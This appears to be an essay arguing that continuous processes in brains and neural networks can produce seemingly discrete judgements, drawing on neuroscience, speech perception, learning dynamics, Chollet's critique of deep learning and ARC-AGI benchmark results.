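V is the voltage across the fibre's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current the experimenter injects. The other three terms are a sodium current, a potassium current and a small leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the membrane's channels are open. Each follows its own smooth equation.

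A spike comes from feedback. A rise in V opens sodium channels, which let in positive charge and raise V further. The sodium channels soon close, potassium channels open, and V falls back. If the stimulus is too weak, the outward currents overcome the feedback before it can produce a spike.

The rates of change in these equations are smooth, so by a standard theorem about differential equations, the state at any fixed later time depends continuously on the stimulus. Between a stimulus that fails to trigger a spike and one that succeeds, there must therefore be stimuli that produce spikes of every intermediate height. In a cold fibre, the range of these stimuli is too narrow for an experimenter to hit. But Kenneth Cole, Rita Guttman and Francisco Bezanilla reported in 1970 that warm squid fibres give graded responses.

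A single ion channel is a protein that opens and closes by changing shape. The change looks like a jump in most recordings because it is too fast for them to follow. It happens at a random moment, with a probability that varies smoothly with the voltage.

### One equation with two outcomes

A much simpler equation shows how a continuous process can look all-or-none:

dx/dt = x − x³.

We can think of x as the balance between "p" and "b", with positive values favouring "p" and negative values favouring "b". The term x pushes the balance away from zero, and the term −x³ stops it from growing forever. The rate of change, x − x³, is zero at −1, 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 the rate is 0.375, so x rises towards 1, and at x = 1.5 it is −1.875, so x falls towards 1. The value 1 is therefore stable, and by symmetry so is −1. Zero is unstable because any push, however small, sends x away from it.

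From a start at x₀, the exact solution is

x(t) = x₀eᵗ / √(1 + x₀²(e²ᵗ − 1)).

| Time | Start at +0.01 | Start at −0.01 | Start at +0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.999 | −0.999 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.91 |

Every positive start leads towards 1 and every negative start towards −1, so the end state is a discontinuous function of the start. But x only reaches the end state after infinite time. At any finite time, the solution is a continuous function of x₀ with a slope of eᵗ at zero. At time 10 the slope is about 22,000, and starts within 0.0000045 of zero still give values within 0.1 of zero. People act after a finite time, so they act on the output of a continuous function.

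A network can do the same thing layer by layer. If each layer replaces x with x + 0.1(x − x³), the function computed by a hundred layers has a slope of about 13,800 at zero.

The equation also predicts that borderline cases take longer to resolve. A start at 0.01 takes about 4.1 units of time to reach 0.5, and a start at 0.0001 takes about 8.7. People are usually slower with borderline cases too. A start at exactly zero would never resolve without noise, much like digital circuits that can hover between 0 and 1.

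### Speech sounds along a scale

The best-known evidence for sharp boundaries in the mind comes from speech. In *The Discrimination of Speech Sounds Within and Across Phoneme Boundaries*, Liberman, Harris and colleagues (1957) asked whether people can tell apart two sounds from different categories more easily than two equally different sounds from the same category. They used artificial syllables that ran in small steps from "b" through "d" to "g". Researchers made such syllables by hand-painting patterns that a machine turned into sound (Haskins Laboratories, *"bdg" Continuum*). Each syllable has two bands of energy, and only the sweep at the start of the upper band changes between syllables.

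Listeners did two tasks. In one, they labelled each syllable. In the other, they heard two different syllables, A and B, then a third, X, and had to say whether X was the same as A or B.

Suppose that listeners hear only the category. Let p be the probability that they label A as "b", and q the probability that they label B as "b". If A and B get different labels, the listener picks the one whose label matches X's. If they get the same label, the listener has to guess. Adding up the cases gives

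probability of a correct answer = ½ + ½(p − q)².

If listeners label two sounds as "b" 98% and 90% of the time and retain only those labels, they should tell the sounds apart in only 50.3% of trials, barely better than guessing. If they label the sounds as "b" 90% and 10% of the time, they should succeed in 82% of trials. Early results were close to these predictions, and many researchers concluded that hearing turns the ear's signal into a category almost at once and discards the rest. They called this *categorical perception*. If they were right, an early stage of hearing would behave like a step function.

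In *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (2022), Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues review why most speech researchers no longer believe it. Few studies found that listeners were truly guessing within a category. The matching task also depends on memory, because the listener must remember A and B while X plays, and the memory of a sound seems to fade faster than the memory of its label. When Schouten and colleagues compared several tasks in 2003, listeners heard differences within a category better the less they had to remember. In the least demanding task, their success did not depend on the category boundary. Roberson and colleagues found in 2009 that the advantage at the boundary also disappeared for colours when people saw them side by side and didn't have to remember them.

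The labelling task has a different weakness. "B" and "p" differ mainly in *voice onset time*, the delay between opening the lips and starting to voice the vowel. It is around 0 milliseconds for a typical "b" and 40 for a typical "p", with the boundary near 20. If we plot the share of "p" answers against this delay, the curve may be steep or shallow, but Apfelbaum and colleagues show that neither shape reveals what the listener heard:

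| What the listener hears | Categories | How the listener answers | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the category | Sharp | Reports it | Steep |
| The delay itself | Sharp cut-off at 20 ms | Reports the category | Steep |
| The delay itself | Graded, such as "60% b" | Always picks the likelier one | Steep |
| Only the category, with errors | Sharp | Reports it | Shallow |
| The delay itself | Graded, such as "60% b" | Answers "b" 60% of the time | Shallow |

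A listener who always picks the more likely category is like a language model that always writes the most probable token. In both cases, the output changes abruptly because only one answer can be given, but everything before that choice can vary gradually.

Other methods measure what happens before people answer. In one experiment, people heard words between *beach* and *peach* while looking at pictures of both. *Moving away from deficiency models* reports that they looked at the peach more when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was 0, even in trials where they went on to click on the beach. Apfelbaum and colleagues describe similar evidence from word recognition, where hearing *king* makes people quicker to recognise *queen*, but less so if the "k" is closer to a "g". Brain recordings show a response about 100 milliseconds after the sound begins that varies with the delay but not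 with the category, and traces of this detail last for up to 900 milliseconds.

McMurray (2022) reviews fifty years of such work in *The myth of categorical perception* and concludes that the strongest forms of the idea are wrong and that there is little strong evidence for any form. He thinks listeners keep the detail because it makes them more flexible. For example, someone who has heard an unclear "b" can change their mind more easily when the rest of the sentence points to "p".

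Children's speech categories also seem to become more graded with age. In older studies with forced choices, children's curves became steeper as they grew up, which looked like progress towards sharp categories. Kutlu, Kim and McMurray (2025), in *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years*, replaced the forced choice with a sliding scale. They tested the same 225 children over several school years on five word pairs, such as *beach* and *peach*, with seven steps between the words. For a sound between the two words, a child with sharp categories and noisy hearing would jump between the ends of the scale from trial to trial, while one with graded categories would keep choosing similar points in the middle. As the children got older, their curves became shallower and their answers more consistent. The steeper curves in the older studies may therefore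 have come from less noise rather than sharper categories.

These results are compatible with people having speech categories. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* describes a long-standing compromise in which listeners hear speech both continuously and categorically. It also notes that the classic pattern appears more reliably for consonants than for vowels. But if listeners keep the graded signal alongside the category, speech is poor evidence that the mind needs discontinuous functions.

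### Does awareness switch on?

Research on consciousness offers a better candidate. According to the *global neuronal workspace* theory of Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, we become aware of something when brain activity suddenly spreads across distant areas and sustains itself through feedback. They call this *ignition*.

Claire Sergent and Dehaene tested the idea in 2004 with the attentional blink. People who spot one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second target that follows within about half a second. Participants rated the second target's visibility on a continuous scale, but their ratings clustered at the two ends. In 2007 Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene briefly showed people a digit and covered it with other symbols after a delay of up to 100 milliseconds. Early brain responses grew steadily with the delay. A later, more widespread response stayed weak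 at short delays, then rose steeply as the delay increased, and people's reports of seeing the digit followed the same pattern.

The clustered ratings are stronger evidence than a steep labelling curve, because the participants didn't have to choose an extreme. But the two-outcome equation produces the same clustering. If x starts at values spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, it is still between −0.5 and 0.5 at time 8 in only about one run in 500. Dehaene and colleagues explain ignition by a similar kind of feedback, in which neurons excite one another. Even if awareness does switch on in this way, a continuous process could be responsible.

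The evidence for ignition is also mixed. The workspace theory predicts ignition when an image disappears, but in 2025 the Cogitate Consortium mostly failed to find it. The consortium worked with supporters of both the workspace theory and a rival theory to test the two against each other.

### A mind that never stands still

Spivey (2007), in *The continuity of mind*, argues that the mind changes continuously rather than stepping from one definite state to the next. He describes the brain's state as a point in a space with very many dimensions, which we can picture as one for each neuron's activity, and thinking as a path through this space. The path is drawn towards *attractors*, stable patterns like the values 1 and −1 in the equation, but often passes near one and moves on. When we say that someone has recognised a word, we are describing a path that has come close enough to an attractor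 to guide what they do.

His mouse-tracking work answers an objection to the eye-tracking results. At any moment a person looks at one picture or the other, so perhaps listeners flip between two definite interpretations and only the average is graded. In 2005 Spivey and colleagues had people move a computer mouse to the picture that matched a word. When the other picture had a similar name, such as *candy* for *candle*, the path of the mouse curved towards that picture. Flipping would have produced a mixture of straight paths and sharp turns. Apfelbaum and colleagues accept that this result rules out the objection.

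Edelman (2008) argues that minds follow the laws of dynamics because they are physical, but that some of their computations must be discrete and symbolic. This conflicts with Spivey's view, but it doesn't support the argument from discontinuity, because Edelman allows that a continuous physical process can implement the discrete computation. A continuous network could then implement it too.

### Sudden learning from small steps

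Insight and stages of development seem to pose a separate problem, because gradient descent changes a network only a little at a time. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli explain how small changes can still produce stages. They study *deep linear networks*, which have several layers of weights but no activation function. These networks can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, but they learn them at an uneven rate.

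The simplest example has one input x and two weights in a row, so its output is w₂w₁x. Let the correct output be sx, where s is the strength of the pattern in the data. If the average of x² is 1, gradient descent with very small steps changes w₁ at the rate w₂(s − w₂w₁), and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − w₂w₁). If both weights start at the same value w, they stay equal and follow

dw/dt = w(s − w²).

For s = 1, this is the two-outcome equation again. With starting weights of 0.01, the network multiplies its input by w², which is 0.0001 at the start, 0.005 at time 2, 0.23 at time 4 and 0.94 at time 6. To an observer, almost nothing happens at first, and then the network learns rapidly. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so both change slowly while they are small. A network with a single weight follows dw/dt = s − w instead, so it learns fastest at the start.

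Real data contain many patterns, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli show that under suitable conditions the network learns each one along its own curve. Starting from w² = 0.0001, it half-learns a pattern of strength 3 at time 1.7, strength 1 at 4.6, and strength 0.5 at 8.5. In their example about living things, the network first learns the strongest pattern, which separates plants from animals, then weaker ones that separate birds from fish, and then one species from another, with a pause before each distinction. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

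*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023) studied insight by comparing 99 people with 99 networks on the same task. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed one of two keys, learning from feedback which key matched which direction of motion. In the hardest trials only 5% of the dots moved together, and people chose correctly about 60% of the time. The dots were also orange or purple, and at first the colour was random. Later the colour began to predict the correct key, but participants weren't told. Anyone who noticed could then get the hardest trials right.

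To decide who had switched suddenly, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each participant's accuracy in the hardest trials. They counted a switch as sudden if the curve was steeper than any in a control group for whom the colour never became useful. They applied the same procedure to the networks, comparing them with control networks.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switches | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
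| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just after the switch | 83% | 86% |

Of the 49 people with a sudden switch, 39 later said that they had used the colour.

Each network had only two inputs, motion and colour. It multiplied each input by a weight and by a second number, called a gate, then added the results and some noise. The sign of the total was its answer. Training adjusted the weights and gates, added noise to each adjustment, and constantly pulled the gates towards zero.

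The pull explains the delay, because a gate can open only if the push from the error is stronger than the pull. The push is the error times the input times the weight. The colour input was about 0.22 and the pull was 0.07, so with an error of 1 the colour weight has to exceed about 0.32. Until then, random changes can build up a useful weight behind a closed gate, which Löwe and colleagues call "silent knowledge". Once the gate begins to open, the weight and the gate strengthen each other, and accuracy rises quickly. Because these random changes differ between networks, some networks switch early, some late and some not at all.

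The networks match people partly because Löwe and colleagues tuned them to. They set the motion inputs so that, before colour became useful, each network was as accurate as one of the people, and they chose a learning rate to match people's average speed. The result also depends on the network's design. Networks without the pull, or with a pull that weakens as a gate approaches zero, didn't show both the delay and the split between those that switched and those that didn't. Only 18 of 99 networks with a hidden layer switched suddenly.

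Löwe and colleagues' networks had no special mechanism for insight, and the same gradual learning rule operated before, during and after the switch. So a sudden improvement in behaviour isn't enough to show that a person learned by a sudden process. People may still reach insights in some other way, and Löwe and colleagues make no claim about what an insight feels like.

### Can an experiment detect a jump?

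Even if some human judgement were discontinuous, no behavioural experiment could prove it, because a steep enough continuous function would give the same results.

Suppose a listener's true boundary between "b" and "p" is a perfect step at 20.5 milliseconds, and we test every whole number of milliseconds from 0 to 40. A ramp that rises from 0 at 20 milliseconds to 1 at 21 agrees with the step at all 41 points. If we tested at smaller intervals, a narrower ramp would still agree with the step at every point tested.

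Noise makes the problem worse. Suppose the boundary is a perfect step at 20 milliseconds, but the listener's hearing adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. The share of "p" answers then rises smoothly, from 16% at 17 milliseconds to 50% at 20 and 84% at 23. If we replace the step with a ramp 1 millisecond wide and keep the same noise, this curve changes by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Detecting such a small difference would take around 400,000 trials with the most informative sound. We would also have to know the size of the noise to within half a percent, because a perfect step with an error of 3.014 milliseconds gives almost exactly the same curve as the ramp.

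The study of insight has this problem too. An S-shaped curve fitted people's accuracy better than a step did, but Löwe and colleagues had averaged the trials in groups of 15, which would smooth out a true step.

Recording from the brain doesn't remove the difficulty, because every instrument has noise and a limited speed. Without Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, a recording of a spike in a cold nerve fibre would look like good evidence for a discontinuity.

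An experiment can, however, detect a slope that isn't too steep, as the sliding scale did for speech. So evidence can count against a jump in a particular judgement, but it can't establish one. Likewise, no test of behaviour can distinguish a neural network with a steep enough slope from a person whose judgement jumps.

### Turing on the continuous brain

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered the reverse objection, that a digital machine can't imitate a continuous nervous system because a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

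Turing agreed that the two kinds of machine are different, but he denied that an interrogator could exploit the difference in the imitation game, his test in which someone exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously changing quantities. Asked for π, it would give a slightly inaccurate answer that a digital computer couldn't predict exactly. But the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the machines apart.

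The same reply applies to a brain in which small errors grow. A digital simulation would soon diverge from the brain it copied, but so would a biological copy that differed from the original by a few molecules, and we wouldn't conclude that the biological copy couldn't think like the original. To imitate a person's conversation, a simulation only has to produce something the person might have said.

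Turing also doubted that the difference between the two kinds of machine was fundamental. He wrote that, strictly speaking, no machines jump from one definite state to another, because "Everything really moves continuously". A light switch passes through positions between off and on, but we ignore them because they rarely matter, and he thought of digital computers in the same way.

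## Does conceptual reasoning need programs rather than smooth maps?

François Chollet, creator of the software library Keras, argues that people reason by building and combining something like computer programs, whereas deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) produces only smooth maps. His argument has changed over the years, and its different versions need different replies.

### Uncrumpling a paper ball

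In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 Keras blog post, Chollet describes each layer of a network as a simple geometric transformation that moves points in a high-dimensional space. He compares the whole network to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper, one movement at a time. Gradient descent has to calculate slopes, so every movement must be smooth and continuous.

He concludes that most programs can't be expressed as deep learning models. He writes that for most tasks, either no network of practical size can do them, or one exists but training may not find it, because the transformation is too complex or there isn't enough suitable data. This is weaker than claiming that no network of any size could do them. But he also says that networks can't reason or plan long-term however much data they get, and that adding more layers would help only superficially.

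Chollet argues that a network needs a *dense sampling*, meaning examples close to every input it will later receive. To land a rocket on the moon, it would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few. He calls the network's ability *local generalisation* and the human ability *extreme generalisation*.

One of his predictions has failed. He wrote that a model couldn't learn to turn product descriptions into code, even from millions of descriptions paired with the code engineers wrote for them. Language models now routinely write software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one that, when given a place to run code, wrote small software libraries for individual puzzle games. These models still consist of layers trained by gradient descent, but they generate one token at a time and take their earlier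 output as input, so describing them as a single smooth map is incomplete.

### A network that sorts

Chollet gives sorting as an example of a simple algorithm that is very hard for networks to learn. But sorting a list of numbers is a continuous function, so it isn't an example of a task that needs jumps. If no number in the list changes by more than 0.01, no entry in the sorted list changes by more than 0.01. For example, the lists (4.99, 5) and (5.01, 5) become (4.99, 5) and (5, 5.01), which are almost the same. A function that outputs which of the two items comes first does jump.

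ReLU units can even sort exactly. For any two numbers a and b,

smaller = b − ReLU(b − a)
larger = a + ReLU(b − a).

Three such comparisons sort three numbers. Starting with 7, 2, 5, we put the first two in order (2, 7, 5), then the last two (2, 5, 7), then the first two again, which changes nothing here but is necessary for some other lists. In 1968 Kenneth Batcher published a general scheme of this kind. It sorts 1,024 numbers with 24,063 comparisons in 55 rounds, so 55 layers of ReLU units are enough, which is a practical size for a network.

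A sorting program still has an advantage, because a few lines of code with two nested loops can sort a list of any length, while the network built for 1,024 numbers can't sort 2,000. This limit comes from the network's fixed size, so a network of threshold units, whose outputs can jump, has it too.

### From what networks can represent to what training finds

By 2020 Chollet was putting more weight on generalisation. Palermo (2021), in *Talk Review*, quotes a lecture in which Chollet distinguished two kinds of abstraction, both of which he thinks intelligence needs. *Value-centric* abstraction compares things by a distance and merges similar ones into a prototype, which he thinks deep learning does well. *Program-centric* abstraction compares the structure of discrete programs and looks for parts they share, as software engineers do when they turn repeated code into a function.

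In the lecture he said that deep learning can't be applied to discrete problems such as sorting or finding prime numbers, though he allowed that someone could embed a discrete problem in a continuous space. He objected that the network then couldn't *interpolate*, that is, work out new answers from nearby known ones, so it would have to be trained on practically every case. For example, 7,919 is prime and 7,920 isn't, but neither fact helps us work out whether 7,921 is prime (it isn't, because it equals 89 × 89). So this objection is that training on examples won't find a suitable network, rather than that no such network exists.

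Chollet has also said that his early work with Christian Szegedy on theorem proving at Google convinced him that gradient descent can't learn discrete algorithms, even when the network can represent the correct solution. We can test this claim by training networks and looking at what they learned.

Chollet still makes the older version of the argument in the current edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. It says that deep learning models are limited in what they can represent, and gives the addition of numbers written as digits as an example. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums such as 4357 + 8936 becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes. Chollet thinks this happens because a chain of continuous transformations is a poor fit for step-by-step ideas such as carrying. He also says that even the best language models add correctly only about 70%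 of the time unless they run code, but doesn't say which models he means or how long the numbers were.

Continuity doesn't explain the mistakes that models make in addition. One column of an addition has only 200 cases (two digits from 0 to 9 and a carry of 0 or 1), and a small network can get all of them exactly right. A model that writes down each carry can use the same small network for every column, much like the running total for parity. A trained model that still makes mistakes has learned a different procedure.

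In a 2017 companion post, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet described a recurrent network as a geometric transformation inside a loop. He thought such networks were still very limited, partly because they pass information from step to step as points in a continuous space. A language model with a chain of thought also runs in a loop, but it passes on discrete tokens.

### John loves Mary

An older argument for symbols doesn't involve continuity. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that mental abilities come in groups, a property they called *systematicity*. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". By contrast, someone who learns a language from a phrasebook may know how to ask for the station without being able to say anything else about stations.

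They explained it by saying that thoughts have parts. If the mind builds the thought "John loves Mary" by putting symbols for John, loving and Mary into a structure with places for the lover and the loved, it already has everything it needs to build "Mary loves John".

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the neural networks of the time couldn't explain why anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". A network with one unit for each complete thought could easily have a unit for the first and none for the second. A network with one unit each for John, loves and Mary would switch on the same three units for both thoughts, so it couldn't tell them apart. A network could avoid both problems by building structured symbols out of its units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn said that it would then merely be hardware for a symbolic machine.

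The same objection applies to networks of threshold units, whose outputs jump, so it isn't about discontinuity. And a network that served as hardware for a symbolic machine would still be a neural network that matched human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn would see this as support for the symbolic view, but it doesn't support the claim that neural networks cannot match human thought.

### Structure in a list of numbers

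Paul Smolensky replied that a network can hold structured thoughts without a separate unit for each symbol. He proposed giving every word and every role its own list of numbers. To represent a word in a role, we multiply each number for the word by each number for the role. To represent a whole thought, we add up the results.

For example, let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the lover role (1, 1) and the loved role (1, −1). In "John loves Mary", multiplying John by each number in the lover role gives (1, 2) and (1, 2), and multiplying Mary by each number in the loved role gives (3, 1) and (−3, −1). Adding the matching pairs gives (4, 3) and (−2, 1).

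| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Second pair | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Lover: half the sum of the pairs | (1, 2), John | (3, 1), Mary |
| Loved: half the difference | (3, 1), Mary | (1, 2), John |

Each of the four numbers that make up a thought depends on both people, yet weighted sums of these numbers recover exactly who loves whom. Reversing the signs of the second pair of numbers swaps the lover and the loved. The same operation works for any two people, including pairs who have never appeared together. So a continuous operation on a list of numbers can act on the structure of a thought.

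In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised two objections. The first was that when a symbolic machine holds the thought "John loves Mary", it contains a symbol for John that can affect what happens next, whereas nothing in Smolensky's list is a symbol for John. This matters to a theory of how the mind is built, but much less to whether a network can do the same task, because the network can still act on who the lover is. The second was that nothing forces a network to use such a code, so showing that networks can be systematic doesn't explain why people always are, as a good theory should. Experiments can test whether ordinary training leads networks to systematic solutions.

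### Learning to combine new words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used made-up instructions to test whether neural networks can combine familiar words in new ways. In 2018 they reported that networks which had learned commands such as "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" usually failed on "jump twice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they reported that a network trained differently could generalize in a human-like way.

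In one of their tests, 25 people saw 14 examples of an artificial language whose words produced rows of coloured circles. "Dax" gave a red circle, "lug" a blue one and "zup" a yellow one. "Dax fep" gave three red circles and "lug fep" three blue ones. The participants then had to work out new instructions such as "zup fep", which should give three yellow circles. Harder ones combined several rules. People gave exactly the right row about 81% of the time.

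Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of such puzzles. Every puzzle had its own rules and word meanings, so the network had to learn how to work out meanings from the examples and combine them, rather than memorise that "zup" means yellow. On the puzzle that people had solved, the network was right about 82% of the time. It also made mistakes similar to people's, partly because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included human-like mistakes in its training.

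The network had no special part for handling symbols, so its systematic behaviour came from training. But in further tests, it failed when the correct output was longer than any it had trained on, and when sentences had new and more complex structures. Someone who knows the rule for "fep" doesn't have this trouble with longer instructions. Fodor and McLaughlin could also say that the network was systematic only because Lake and Baroni chose its training for that purpose. This is true, though a child who hears the same words in ever-changing combinations also gets a lot of practice.

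### An algorithm inside a network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the weights of a small transformer, because correct answers alone don't show how a network found them. The network had learned addition that wraps around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on about 30% of them. It soon memorised these but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose rapidly to almost 100%. Researchers call this *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that by then the network was carrying out an algorithm based on trigonometry:

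1. It places the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly around a circle by turning each one into the sine and cosine of an angle. The number 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Here the sum is 477.9°, which is the same direction as 117.9°. Going once around the circle subtracts 113 automatically.
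3. It gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the sum. The number 37 is at 117.9°, so the difference is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible.

One circle isn't enough in practice, because 38 scores 0.998, almost as high as 37, and the network only approximates the multiplications. The network therefore used five circles at once, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart. If we add the five scores with equal weight, 37 gets 5 and 38 gets about −2.

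Gradient descent found this algorithm from sums and their answers alone, and every step before the final choice of the highest score is continuous. This contradicts the claim that gradient descent can't learn discrete algorithms. It is also a counterexample to Chollet's argument that a network can't use a continuous space to work out new answers to a discrete problem, because the network used the circles to get the right answers for thousands of pairs that weren't in its training data.

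Other parts of his argument still hold. Thirty per cent of all cases is a dense sampling, and a child needs far fewer examples to learn how a clock works. The algorithm also works only for a clock with 113 hours, so it would fail on one with 114. Addition on a circle suits a continuous method unusually well, unlike finding prime numbers.

### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), a test of the ability he thought deep learning lacked. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

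For several years, the results supported Chollet. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, plain language models became about 50,000 times larger between 2019 and 2025, but their scores rose only from 0% to around 10%. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, scored 76% at about $200 per task. With more computing, it reached 88% at over $20,000 per task. Chollet writes that o3 was the first AI model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, his term for the ability to handle new problems, though it still failed at some tasks that people find very easy.

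The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was meant to be harder for machines but not for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task without training. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, tested o3 on it in May 2025, and o3 scored 3.0%. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5%.

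ARC-AGI-3, which Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) introduce in *ARC-AGI-3*, uses simple games without instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. These are some of the highest scores with ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
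| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra's score of 62.7% depends on how many actions it took, so it doesn't mean that Astra failed at 37.3% of the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level is scored by dividing the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. A model that takes 100 actions where that player took 10 therefore gets 1% for the level. By the same measure, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

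The harness also greatly affects scores. After each action, the standard harness discards a model's private reasoning and keeps only the notes the model carries forward. With a second harness, which preserves the reasoning and summarises long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. Chollet accepts such settings as fair if they weren't made for the benchmark and any customer can use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

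### A success for networks or for programs?

Chollet doesn't regard these scores as a refutation. In comments on o3 that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, he calls the model a form of "deep learning-guided program search". On this view, a chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language. The model searches among many such programs, presumably using another model to evaluate them, and then carries one out. Chollet had predicted in 2020 that future systems would combine program search with deep learning, so he can count o3 as a success for the hybrid view, although his account of how o3 works was partly a guess.

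ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took notes on a game in a compact code it had invented, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was part of a plan for moving pieces. Gary Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that networks should be combined with symbols, finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds symbolic models of its surroundings (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He adds that the key question is how robust this ability is, and that nobody outside the company knows much about how the system works.

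Both men are partly right about plain networks. The earlier models, which answered without a chain of thought, did badly on ARC-AGI even after growing enormously, and writing out intermediate steps clearly helped. But the argument from discontinuity also rests on the premise that nothing added to a network can supply what it lacks. If written symbols supply it, that premise is false, whether we call the result a neural network or a hybrid.

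It also matters how much of the work the addition does, and some systems leave much of it to ordinary software. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system that can build each game as a runnable program and use it to plan. Its makers report a score of 100% on the public games. In these cases, the network only has to write the rules as code, and a conventional computer then follows them exactly.

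Astra's 62.7% is different, because the standard harness provides no tools for running code, so the network had to write its notes, read them and apply the rules itself. Long private reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain Astra's scores either. With the second harness, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", though it could still build on its earlier work.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a self-published 2026 paper by Case and Danger, describes a purely symbolic program that searches for rules without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. These scores come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared exactly with each other or with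 GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5%. Still, the symbolic program alone is far cheaper and far less capable than the best language models.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks are still new to the models. The format of ARC-AGI-3 was public before Anthropic finished Claude Opus 5, so the company could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a private test with other puzzle games, in which Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results fit Chollet's view that networks generalise only near their training data, but they come from a single test of one model, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for Astra.

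When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize also expected machines to keep needing more actions than people to learn a game. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

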